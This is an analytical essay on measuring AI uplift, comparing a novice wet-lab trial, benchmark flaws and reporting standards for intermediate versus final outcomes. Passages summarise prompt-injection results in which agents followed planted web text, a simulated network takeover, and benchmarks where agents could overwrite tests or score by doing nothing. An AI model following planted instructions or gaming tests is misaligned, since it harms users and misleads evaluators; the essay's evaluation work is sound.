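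Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring liquids, which served as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The trial's primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which is less than making a virus from scratch. The designers kept the tasks separate for safety, so participants produced the virus from DNA that the organisers supplied rather than DNA they had assembled themselves. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. No participant carried a single product through all three tasks, although Active Site's post describes the primary outcome as "end-to-end".

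### From the primary outcome to the smallest steps

The table starts with the primary outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial, and ends with an exploratory analysis of smaller steps. The P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI.

| Type of result | Measure | With AI | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.759 |
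| Single tasks | Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| | Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.752 |
| | Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.192 |
| | RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.290 |
| Pre-registered milestones | Cell culture | 75.3% | 64.5% | 0.099 |
| | Molecular cloning | 28.6% | 23.7% | 0.307 |
| | Virus production | 13.0% | 13.2% | 0.607 |
| | RNA measurement | 18.2% | 9.2% | 0.084 |
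| Exploratory analysis | 22 procedural steps | Ahead at 21 | Ahead at 1 | |

Cell culture came closest to a clear effect. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and a simple correction would require a P value below 0.0125. Attendance may also have depended on whether people had AI, which could bias the comparison.

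The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). That average counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole study period, so the difference reflects both how quickly people succeeded and how many did. Speed did not differ significantly between the groups on the other core tasks.

In molecular cloning, more people reached the milestone with AI than without it, but fewer finished. With AI, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 of them (55%) finished. Without AI, 18 reached it and 14 of them (78%) finished. AI may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, which would make the two groups no longer comparable from that point on, so the lower rate does not show that AI made people worse at the last stage.

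In the AI group, 10 people reached the virus milestone and 14 met the success criterion, so at least 4 succeeded without reaching the milestone. The two measured different things, and the researchers had made the success criterion easier.

### A threshold changed before unblinding

After the trial, the researchers lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure. They said participants had received too little material to reach the original threshold, and they set the new one to match what their own staff could achieve. They made the change before *unblinding*, when analysts learn which results belong to which group.

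The timing matters because the choice of threshold can determine which group does better. Suppose 12 people in one group and 8 in the other clear a low threshold, but 4 and 6 clear a high one. A researcher who knew which group each person was in could pick the threshold that favoured their preferred group. Without that knowledge, a researcher can't deliberately favour one group, though the change can still help one by chance. The paper discloses the change, unlike cases of outcome switching, but giving the results under the original threshold too would be more reassuring.

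### Why 21 of 22 steps is not 22 findings

If the 22 steps were independent and AI made no difference, the AI group would have about a 1 in 180,000 chance of leading at 21 or more. But the steps are nested, so anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts as having reached the first four. Suppose that, by chance, 60 people in one group and 50 in the other start a task, and that half of those remaining in each group drop out at every later step. The first group then leads at every step because of a single difference at the start.

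The 22 steps come from four tasks. If luck at the start of a task decided which group led throughout it, the AI group would have a 1 in 16 chance of leading in all four. The four tasks are not independent either, because the same people attempted several of them.

Many of the steps also require little progress. Four require only that a participant reported starting a task, and three require only that the participant asked for materials, whether or not they were the right ones. For virus production, the two groups were practically tied on the pre-registered milestone, but the analysis used a cut-off one fifth as high. The AI group's lead therefore partly reflects people being more willing or able to begin. This could still matter, since participants must start a task to finish it.

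### Too few completions to detect an effect

The trial's planners assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, which made the chance of detecting a difference much lower. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result.

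The table shows how many people the trial would have needed, given its observed completion rate. It uses the earlier calculation for treatment failures in Nairobi, adjusted for a one-sided test and a 90% chance of detection.

| Completion without AI | Completion with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (assumed) | 40.4% (assumed) | 75 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% (tripled) | 110 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (doubled) | 350 |
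| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times) | 1,800 |

Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

The result also depended on which people happened to succeed at which tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production, so completing the core meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at cloning, nine at virus production and five at both. In the AI group, 12 succeeded at cloning, 14 at virus production and four at both. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have succeeded at both. As Active Site acknowledges, one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better.

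*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 forecasters and experts taken before the results came out. Like the planners, they expected more success than the results showed. Their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

### What the pooled and ordinal models add

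After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more information from the data. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so each task's results influence the estimates for the others. It also allows for differences in skill between participants.

For a typical task of this kind, AI multiplies the success rate by an estimated 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between cutting the success rate by about a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6, and about an 86% chance that AI helps at all.

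The pooled estimate is more informative than the nine completions, but it measures benefit across the tasks rather than completion of the whole core. It draws heavily on the easier tasks, because the warm-up and cell culture account for 78% of all successes in the trial. It therefore can't show that AI helps as much with the harder tasks, or that more people would finish the core. The model's estimate for the core is a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This is above one only because the model also uses the other results, since fewer people actually finished the core with AI than without it.

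The *ordinal model* uses the furthest step that each person reached in a task. It estimates a single ratio R for each task, such that for every step k

odds of reaching step k with AI = R × odds of reaching step k without AI

If R is 1.5, AI would raise the share of people who reach a step from 50% to 60%, or from 5% to about 7%. The probability that R is above one ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. The model is a better summary than 21 of 22 because it counts each person once per task.

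However, the ordinal model assumes that AI helps by the same ratio at every step. If the AI group leads at the early steps, where there are many people, the model can make AI appear to help at the end, where there are few people to check this against. The assumption is doubtful for cloning, where the AI group led until the last step and then fell behind. The model supports the claim that people with AI got further, but it is weak evidence that they were more likely to finish.

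### A step that the scoring overcounted

One of the steps also gave the false impression that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. In the AI group, 56 people counted as having requested the correct materials for cloning, but only 12 completed the task.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked participants' laboratory notebooks to see which materials they had used. Many had requested both correct and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones.

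| AI group, molecular cloning | People | Share who completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as requesting the correct materials | 56 | 21% |
| Used the correct materials in their last attempt | 33 | 36% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 41% |

Nearly half of the 56 therefore had no chance of succeeding, however good their laboratory skills were. Transcripts showed that the models had often given them wrong advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

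Newer models could help novices a lot if the failures in the trial came from bad advice, but not much if they came from clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes. But the 41% is an upper estimate of what better advice could achieve at this task, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled.

### Which result each account put first

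The paper's abstract reports the primary outcome first, then the single tasks, the pooled estimate and the steps. It concludes that AI "did not substantially increase" the completion of complex procedures. That conclusion fits the trial's participants, but the trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

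Active Site's post also starts with the lack of a significant advantage. It then reports a positive trend, with the AI group ahead at 16 of 17 steps, whereas the paper counts 21 of 22. Next, it gives the completion rates of 5% and 7%, followed by a best estimate of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range is the interval from the pooled model, which is much narrower than the interval for the rates themselves. A reader would naturally take it as the uncertainty in the difference between the two rates.

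In a personal commentary for METR, a member of the trial team mentions signs of help at individual steps, then the lack of a significant effect on completion. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, gives the same findings in the opposite order. Either order is fair because readers get both findings.

The headline of Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* reports only the most favourable task and omits that 55% of people without AI also succeeded at it. The article mentions that overall completion did not improve, but someone who saw only the headline could credit AI with all of the 69%.

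### No uplift, or a head start

The trial is evidence against the large effects that people expected mid-2025 models to have on how often novices complete this kind of work. The 95% confidence interval for completion with AI is about 2% to 13%, well below the planners' 40% and the forecasters' 27%. The trial does not show that AI made no difference, because a doubling of the completion rate would probably have gone undetected.

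The other reading is that AI gave people a head start, which a longer trial might have turned into more completions. The cell culture results make a head start plausible, since half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. But a longer trial could also shrink the difference by giving people without AI time to catch up. It would at least produce more completions in both groups, which would make any difference easier to detect.

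Even if every novice eventually finished the procedure, speed could matter to someone with limited time or money. A report that leads with the steps novices reached should therefore explain why reaching them is useful in itself, rather than assume that those novices would go on to finish.

### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier trial illustrates the same gap between finishing a procedure and getting the intended result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used the internet alone, and five also used OpenAI's o1. Each participant had two attempts at the three-day task.

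| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's text gives completion rates of 80% and 60%, but one person in each group finished the procedure without making detectable protein, so the rates of confirmed success are 60% and 40%. With five people per group, none of these differences is good evidence of an effect. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what the participants could have done alone.

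Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should stop aiming for statistical power in such studies and instead describe in detail how people use AI. They recommend dividing a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed an earlier segment. Researchers could then see whether AI helps with the later segments, which few people reached in the Active Site trial. Observation also revealed problems that a success rate would miss, such as AI instructions to press a red button that did not exist.

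Detailed observation is a good way to learn how AI helps or misleads people, but it can't replace a comparison large enough to show whether AI changes how many people succeed. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such a task works well if AI has a large effect. If nobody in Active Site's internet group had completed the core, five completions in the AI group would have been statistically significant. If the effect were smaller, almost nobody in either group would finish, and we would learn little from the trial.

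### Written biology tests

AI has helped novices much more on written and computer-based tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio is large partly because accuracy without AI was low. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, it was about 5%, compared with 17% with AI.

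Models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix failed experiments, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, according to Hindustan Times. Novices with AI scored 28%, and the best models alone scored 55 to 61%. The novices evidently did not get the models' best performance, as also happened in the British study in which members of the public used AI to identify medical conditions.

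The 4.16-fold result and the Active Site trial's findings are compatible because they come from different tasks and outcome measures. A test question supplies the relevant facts in technical language and requires only an answer. A novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem, describe it, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the right one by hand. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video demonstrates technique better.

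Scores on written tests are also nearing the maximum. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer help distinguish between models, although the harder ones still do. A high score therefore shows that a model has much of the necessary knowledge, but it is a poor estimate of how many more people could do the work with its help.

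### Tests of newer models

The Active Site trial used models that are now more than a year old. The commentary for METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and suggests repeating such trials about twice a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that went to fixed costs, so adding another model would be relatively cheap.

Newer tests mostly stop short of having novices do laboratory work:

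- Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but a small sample with one large outlier is weak evidence for that.
- Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents records from real laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. This is a partial-credit score, not the share of decisions they got right.
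- OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data in November 2026, because existing tests built on polished images and charts may miss the ambiguity of real results.
- Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own.

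These tests can identify gaps in a model's knowledge or judgement, but none measures how many people complete a procedure. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low given how much the models' advice has improved, but only another trial can test them.

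### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics accept the trial's result but argue that novices are the wrong group to study. A trained biologist stuck on one problem can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, so a model could help a biologist earlier than it helps a beginner. Past attackers have often had scientific training. If models do help trained people earlier, a policy triggered only when novices complete the work would come too late.

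The case for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts, so even a small increase in their success rate could add many capable people. The trial also settled a disagreement about how well novices do without AI, which gives later trials a baseline. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore considered novice uplift relevant to the risk, though a fivefold increase in laboratory success only about doubled their estimate.

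The objection is a good reason to test trained people as well, but not to ignore the trial with novices. Experts are harder to test because they are difficult to recruit and differ greatly in skill. One solution is to have each expert do two tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare that person's two results. The tasks would need to be similar enough for the comparison to be fair. The METR commentary recommends starting pilot studies with experts now, since trials of novel research will also need new definitions of success.

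## What the cases share and how to choose a headline measure

In the laboratory trial, novices with AI did better than novices without it at almost every step but completed the core tasks slightly less often. The table compares that result with nine other cases.

| Case | Intermediate measure | Final outcome | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm drugs (CAST) | Drugs suppressed extra beats in 75% of patients | 7.7% died on the drugs, 3.0% on placebo | The drugs did harm that the count of extra beats did not reflect |
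| Laptops in Peru | About one laptop per pupil, against almost none | No significant gain in maths or reading | Lessons changed little |
| Web research and office work (Comet on KNOWS) | 70.0% average checkpoint fraction | 2.7% of tasks finished | Missing one of about 25 requirements fails the task |
| Code fixes (METR's maintainer study) | About 58% passed the tests | Maintainers would merge about 33%, after adjustment | Tests miss poor quality and some faults |
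| AI research at Anthropic | Code per engineer up more than 45 times | Pace of progress up about 2 times | Research needs more than code |
| Medical advice to the public (GPT-4o) | Model alone named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases | Fewer than 34.5% of users' answers did | Users left out symptoms and overlooked good suggestions |
| Clinics in Nairobi | Odds of a better-rated treatment plan 1.71 times as high with AI | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without, before adjustment for clinic and clinician | Too few failures to detect a modest effect |
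| Text planted for web agents (o1 on WASP) | 85.7% of attacks begun | 16.7% completed | The agent made mistakes after the first step |
| Simulated network attack (Mythos Preview on The Last Ones) | 69% of steps, on average | Takeover in 3 of 10 runs | Later steps are probably harder |
| Novices in a laboratory | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps | 5.2% completed the core with AI, 6.6% without | Too few completions to detect a modest effect |

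The two numbers in the same row often have different units. Comet's 70.0% is an average share of the work in each task, while its 2.7% is a share of tasks, so dividing one by the other does not give a conversion rate. For o1, both numbers are shares of the same 84 cases, so their ratio shows that about one in five of the attacks that began succeeded.

### Four causes of the gap

Some gaps between intermediate and final scores exist because the later steps are harder, as they probably are on The Last Ones, or because there are many of them. Such gaps tend to close as systems improve, so a high intermediate score is an early sign of final success. An evaluator can check for this cause by starting some runs just before the difficult step.

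Other gaps exist because the intermediate measure leaves out part of the goal. A patch can pass every test and still be unreadable, and a drug can stop extra heartbeats and still kill the patient. Improving the intermediate score may not narrow such a gap. Suppose 80% of an agent's patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge half of those, or 40% of the total. If all of the next model's patches pass but its code is equally careless, maintainers would merge about 50%, and the gap would grow from 40 to about 50 percentage points. Evaluators can measure what the tests leave out by grading the same outputs on both measures, as METR did.

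In medicine and education, people often fail to use what the technology offers. Better models help here only if they change what users do, for example by asking them for a missing symptom. Training and design may help more, as at Penda Health, where clinicians left fewer alerts unresolved after they received coaching and a faster tool. Testing the model alone and then with its intended users shows how much performance is lost when people use it.

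Finally, the study may be too small to detect the final effect. Readers then can't tell whether there is a gap, and they can't conclude that the early gains came to nothing without first checking the range of effects that fit the data. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the Nairobi results are consistent with AI causing anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

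A case can have several of these causes. In the laboratory trial, nine completions were too few to compare the groups, and many participants also got wrong advice about materials from the models.

### Which measure is cautious

A cautious headline measure is more likely to understate the support for a claim than to overstate it, so a false claim is unlikely to look true. The choice of measure therefore depends on the claim.

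The final outcome is the cautious measure for the claim that "this system can do the job". Comet's 2.7% may understate its usefulness if a user could have repaired some of the failed files in a few minutes, but it would not lead a customer to expect finished work and receive an unusable slide deck, as the 70.0% might.

For "this system is safe", an earlier stage is often cautious. If every successful attack must pass through a certain stage, then

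P(attack succeeds) = P(stage reached) × P(attack succeeds | stage reached)

The success rate therefore can't exceed the rate at which attacks reach the intermediate stage. o1 followed the planted text in 85.7% of cases and completed the attack in about 19% of those, for a success rate of 16.7%. The 19% reflects how well that agent could carry out the attacker's instructions in 2025. If a more capable agent followed planted text equally often and made no mistakes afterwards, the same attacks would succeed in 85.7% of cases. A developer who called o1 safe because of the 16.7% figure would be relying on the agent's failure to complete attacks it had begun.

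*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, uses the same reasoning. In its invented example, a developer treats a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has the skill. Similarly, a high rate of attacks begun does not prove that an agent is dangerous, but it undermines a claim that the agent is safe.

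The rule about safety claims has four limits:

- The stage must be unavoidable. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, some attacks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded although the agent never clicked the planted link, so the click rate was not an upper limit.
- Agents can also fail the early stage through weakness, as some did in RedTeamCUA when they never found the page with the planted text.
- The early measure must be able to come out low. A threshold based on the share of code that AI writes would now raise the alarm whether or not research had sped up.
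- The rule covers how often something happens, not differences between groups. If 60% of people with AI and 50% without it reach a stage, AI's effect on completion could in principle be anything from −50 to +60 percentage points. CAST is an example of a treatment that improved the intermediate measure and worsened the final one.

Because of the last limit, neither measure is automatically cautious for claims about uplift or the benefit of a drug or security defence. The relevant number for a claim that a defence prevents damage is the reduction in completed attacks.

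### Does leading with early stages exaggerate danger?

An evaluator who uses attacks begun as the headline measure may alarm people about attacks that mostly fail. A company might then withhold a useful product, and readers might discount the next warning. The misquoted WASP figures are an example of such exaggeration. McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough reports should help governments avoid too much caution as well as too little.

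A report can give both numbers in one sentence, such as "Planted text diverted the agent in 86% of cases, and the attacker's goal was achieved in 17%." This works in an abstract, but a chart title may have room for only one number.

In that case, the evaluator should choose the headline measure to fit the claim. "This agent is dangerous today" is a claim about what attackers can achieve with it, so completed attacks are the cautious measure. A researcher announcing that attackers can take over the agent should therefore lead with takeovers. The diversion rate should come first only when the claim is meant to reassure, as when a developer announces that its agent resists attacks.

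### A reporting procedure

The following steps make it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results, and easier for readers to notice if someone has.

1. Before the test, write down the final outcome, the headline measure, the claim it will support and the result that would count against that claim. Give a dated copy to somebody outside the team.
2. Record every stage separately and report each one as a share of all the runs that started.
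3. Give the conversion rates between stages, and label them as conversion rates.
4. Score an agent that does nothing on the same tasks. If possible, score people too, using the same measure.
5. State the number of tasks and runs, and give a confidence interval for each main result.
6. Name the measure in the title or abstract. If it is an intermediate measure, put the final outcome beside it.
7. Disclose every change made after the test began, and give the results under both the old rule and the new one.

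For the fourth step, evaluators can also check the starting conditions. Huang and colleagues confirm before every run that the attacker's goal is not already met, so that they don't count an existing setting as a successful attack.

Suppose a company tests an agent on 200 refund requests. For each request, a program checks whether the agent found the right order, worked out the right amount, paid it and left other customers' accounts unchanged. The agent passes 580 of the 800 checks, or 72.5%. The company also asks experienced clerks to handle the same requests, and they complete 170 without error. Its press release reads:

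> Our refund agent achieves a 73% success rate, close to the 85% of experienced clerks.

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The agent's figure is a share of checks, while the clerks' is a share of whole requests. An agent that did nothing would score 25% on the first measure, because it would never change another customer's account. The stages give a clearer picture:

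| Stage | Runs | Share of all 200 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right order | 180 | 90% | 90% |
| Also worked out the right amount | 140 | 70% | 78% |
| Also paid it | 70 | 35% | 50% |
| Also left other accounts unchanged | 60 | 30% | 86% |

A corrected version reads:

> Our agent completed 30% of 200 refund requests without error (95% confidence interval 24% to 37%), compared with 85% for experienced clerks (79% to 89%). It worked out the right amount for 70% of requests but paid it for only 35%. In 10 runs it paid correctly but also changed another customer's account. An agent that did nothing would complete no requests. We chose completed requests as the headline measure before the test and have not changed the scoring.

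The corrected version is less impressive but more useful, because the developer learns from it that half of the remaining runs fail at payment, and customers learn about the altered accounts.

If all 200 requests had come from fraudsters and the company wanted to claim that its agent resisted fraud, the best headline would instead be the 70% of runs in which the agent accepted the request and worked out a payment. The agent may have failed to pay in half of those runs only because it could not operate the payment system.

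### Testing whether an intermediate measure predicts the final outcome

Sometimes the final outcome is too slow or expensive to measure for every new model, and an evaluator wants to use an intermediate measure instead. Medical researchers check a surrogate by comparing effects across many trials. Manyara and colleagues want authors to report that evidence, or the lack of it. AI evaluators can do something similar with one data point per model:

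1. Run a varied set of models on the same tasks with the same settings, and record both measures.
2. Fit the relationship on the older models and use it to predict the final results of newer ones.
3. Compare the predictions with the actual results, including how often the model with the higher intermediate score also has the better final result.

The published OSWorld 2.0 results allow a rough version of this test. Across the seven agents for which an earlier table gives both a partial score and a completion rate, the best-fitting line is

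completion rate = 0.79 × partial score − 22.9

with both measures in percentage points. The R² is 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the seven. From its partial score of 62.7%, the line predicts that it would complete 26.4% of tasks, and Snorkel AI measured 27.3%.

Despite that apparently strong result, the 95% prediction interval is wide, from about 16% to 37%. The seven agents form 21 pairs. In the 14 pairs whose partial scores differ by more than seven points, the agent with the higher score always completed more tasks. In four of the seven closer pairs, the agent with the higher score completed fewer tasks. Partial scores are therefore good enough to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but they are a poor way to choose between the leading agents, which is what customers usually want to do.

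The correlation of 0.94 is also uncertain. With only seven agents, the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval is about 0.62, well below the 0.85 that the German institute IQWiG requires of a surrogate. The testers used different settings, and Anthropic modified some tasks. Part of the correlation arises because finishing a task normally raises both measures. Assuming each finished task earned full credit, the correlation between the completion rate and the average score on only the unfinished tasks is about 0.84.

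General ability also raises almost every score, so over a wide enough range of models, two measures can rise together even if improving one does nothing for the other. Changes to a single model are more informative. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had longer to think, its partial score rose by 7.6 points. The line predicts about six more completed tasks out of 108, but the model completed one fewer. Both of its scores are below the range of the seven agents, so this is only weak evidence that the relationship fails for changes in thinking time.

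Evaluators should hold out all the models from one developer when they test their predictions, since related models may share the same strengths. They should also repeat the test regularly, because a developer who trains a model to meet individual requirements could raise its partial score without improving its ability to finish tasks.

If the final outcome is too dangerous to observe, evaluators can validate the measure against a harmless substitute, such as the virus in the novice trial. They still have to argue that success with the substitute would carry over to the dangerous task.

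### When the final measure is wrong

Measuring completion does not help if the test for completion is faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used agent benchmarks. They asked whether only an agent with the intended skill could solve each task, and whether passing the final check meant the agent had done the task. Seven had problems with the tasks, and seven had problems with the checks. The table gives examples from these benchmarks and from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark the team helped repair.

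| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | On impossible requests, an unchanged booking system counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or layout in memory | Overstates the share of correct code by about 31 points |
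| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | A command in the database log counts even if the database never ran it | Overstates success by about 33 points |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Understates one agent's success by 28 points |

These flaws date from 2025, and developers may have fixed some of them. They are still a good argument for the do-nothing baseline, because the idle agent scored 38% on τ-bench and an agent based on GPT-4o scored only 35%.

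Intermediate records can reveal such errors. If an agent passes the final check without having opened the relevant file, someone should read the run. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) takes this approach in a test of agents that try to improve on published scientific models. One agent does the work, and a separate agent scores the result on data the first agent has not seen. A third agent, whose judgement the researchers have compared with people's, reads every run for signs of cheating.

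A correct final measure can also be too narrow. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), responding to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a success rate treats all failures alike. An agent that returns an answer in the wrong format gets the same zero as one that deletes a company's database. The researchers also read full transcripts of τ-bench runs and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The final scores did not show this.

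The Princeton researchers recommend running each task several times, and used five runs in their own study of 14 models. They also suggest saying whether a person will check the agent's work, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a good assistant but a poor choice for handling payments without supervision.

Completion measures can also favour a developer's own product, as an over-aligned school test can. A company that builds the agent and writes the tasks can choose tasks that suit its agent. Tasks written independently reduce this problem, and keeping some of them private makes it harder to train for the test.

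### What AI reporting guidance asks for

Existing guidance covers much of the procedure above, but it leaves evaluators a lot of freedom in choosing the headline. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Its practices are voluntary. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators:

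- document whether a benchmark fits the purpose of the evaluation directly or is only a proxy
- report the uncertainty in their results
- avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested

According to the Princeton comment, the draft also suggests reporting results for individual test items as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. An evaluator who did all of this would give readers most of what they need to spot an intermediate measure. Neither account mentions a rule about which measure should come first.

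In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the thing of interest directly, is related to it in theory or predicts later outcomes. It also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. The document does not cover agent tests, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results, and many of the largest gaps between progress and completion occur in those areas.

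The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published with their review, does cover agents. Its 13 reporting items include statistical significance, guidance on interpreting flawed results, a human or other non-AI baseline, and a baseline from a trivial agent. None of the ten benchmarks in the review satisfied every reporting item. The checklist thoroughly addresses whether a passing result means the agent finished the task, but no reporting item requires results at each stage or the final outcome beside a partial score.

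STREAM is the most detailed of these documents on reporting safety tests. Its first version has 28 criteria, which require developers, among other things, to explain which threat a test concerns, say what scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and state whether they set those thresholds before the test. Developers must also report uncertainty, compare the model with people or explain why not, and say what evidence would have changed their conclusion.

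STREAM lets the evaluator choose the headline measure. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases, and ask evaluators to justify their choice briefly. One of their example answers describes a test that awards a point for each correctly described step of a laboratory protocol. A report could meet the criterion with such a score without including the number of protocols that were correct from start to finish.

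That omission could matter a great deal. Suppose every protocol has six steps and a model gets 47% of all steps right. The share of protocols it gets completely right could be anywhere from zero, if it makes at least one mistake in each, to 47%, if it gets each one either entirely right or entirely wrong. If success on each step is independent of the others, the share is about 1%. STREAM requires developers to mention major differences between the tested ability and the real one. That might prompt a careful author to explain this problem, but it's possible to comply without reporting how many protocols the model got completely right.

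NIST's newer draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), comes closer to addressing final outcomes. It describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments of an AI system's real-world effects. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being useful once people make it their target.

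Binding rules may not provide guidance on rigorous reporting soon, since *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing regulations and frameworks lacked it. According to the International Network's document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require evaluations to show external validity, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to the real world. Evidence that an intermediate measure predicts the final outcome could help meet that requirement.

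The simplest improvement would be to borrow a rule from CONSORT-Surrogate, under which an abstract should state that the primary outcome is a surrogate and name the outcome it replaces. STREAM and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist could each add an equivalent item. For the laboratory test above, one sentence would be enough: "This score is the share of protocol steps described correctly, and we did not test whether anyone could complete a protocol with the model's help."
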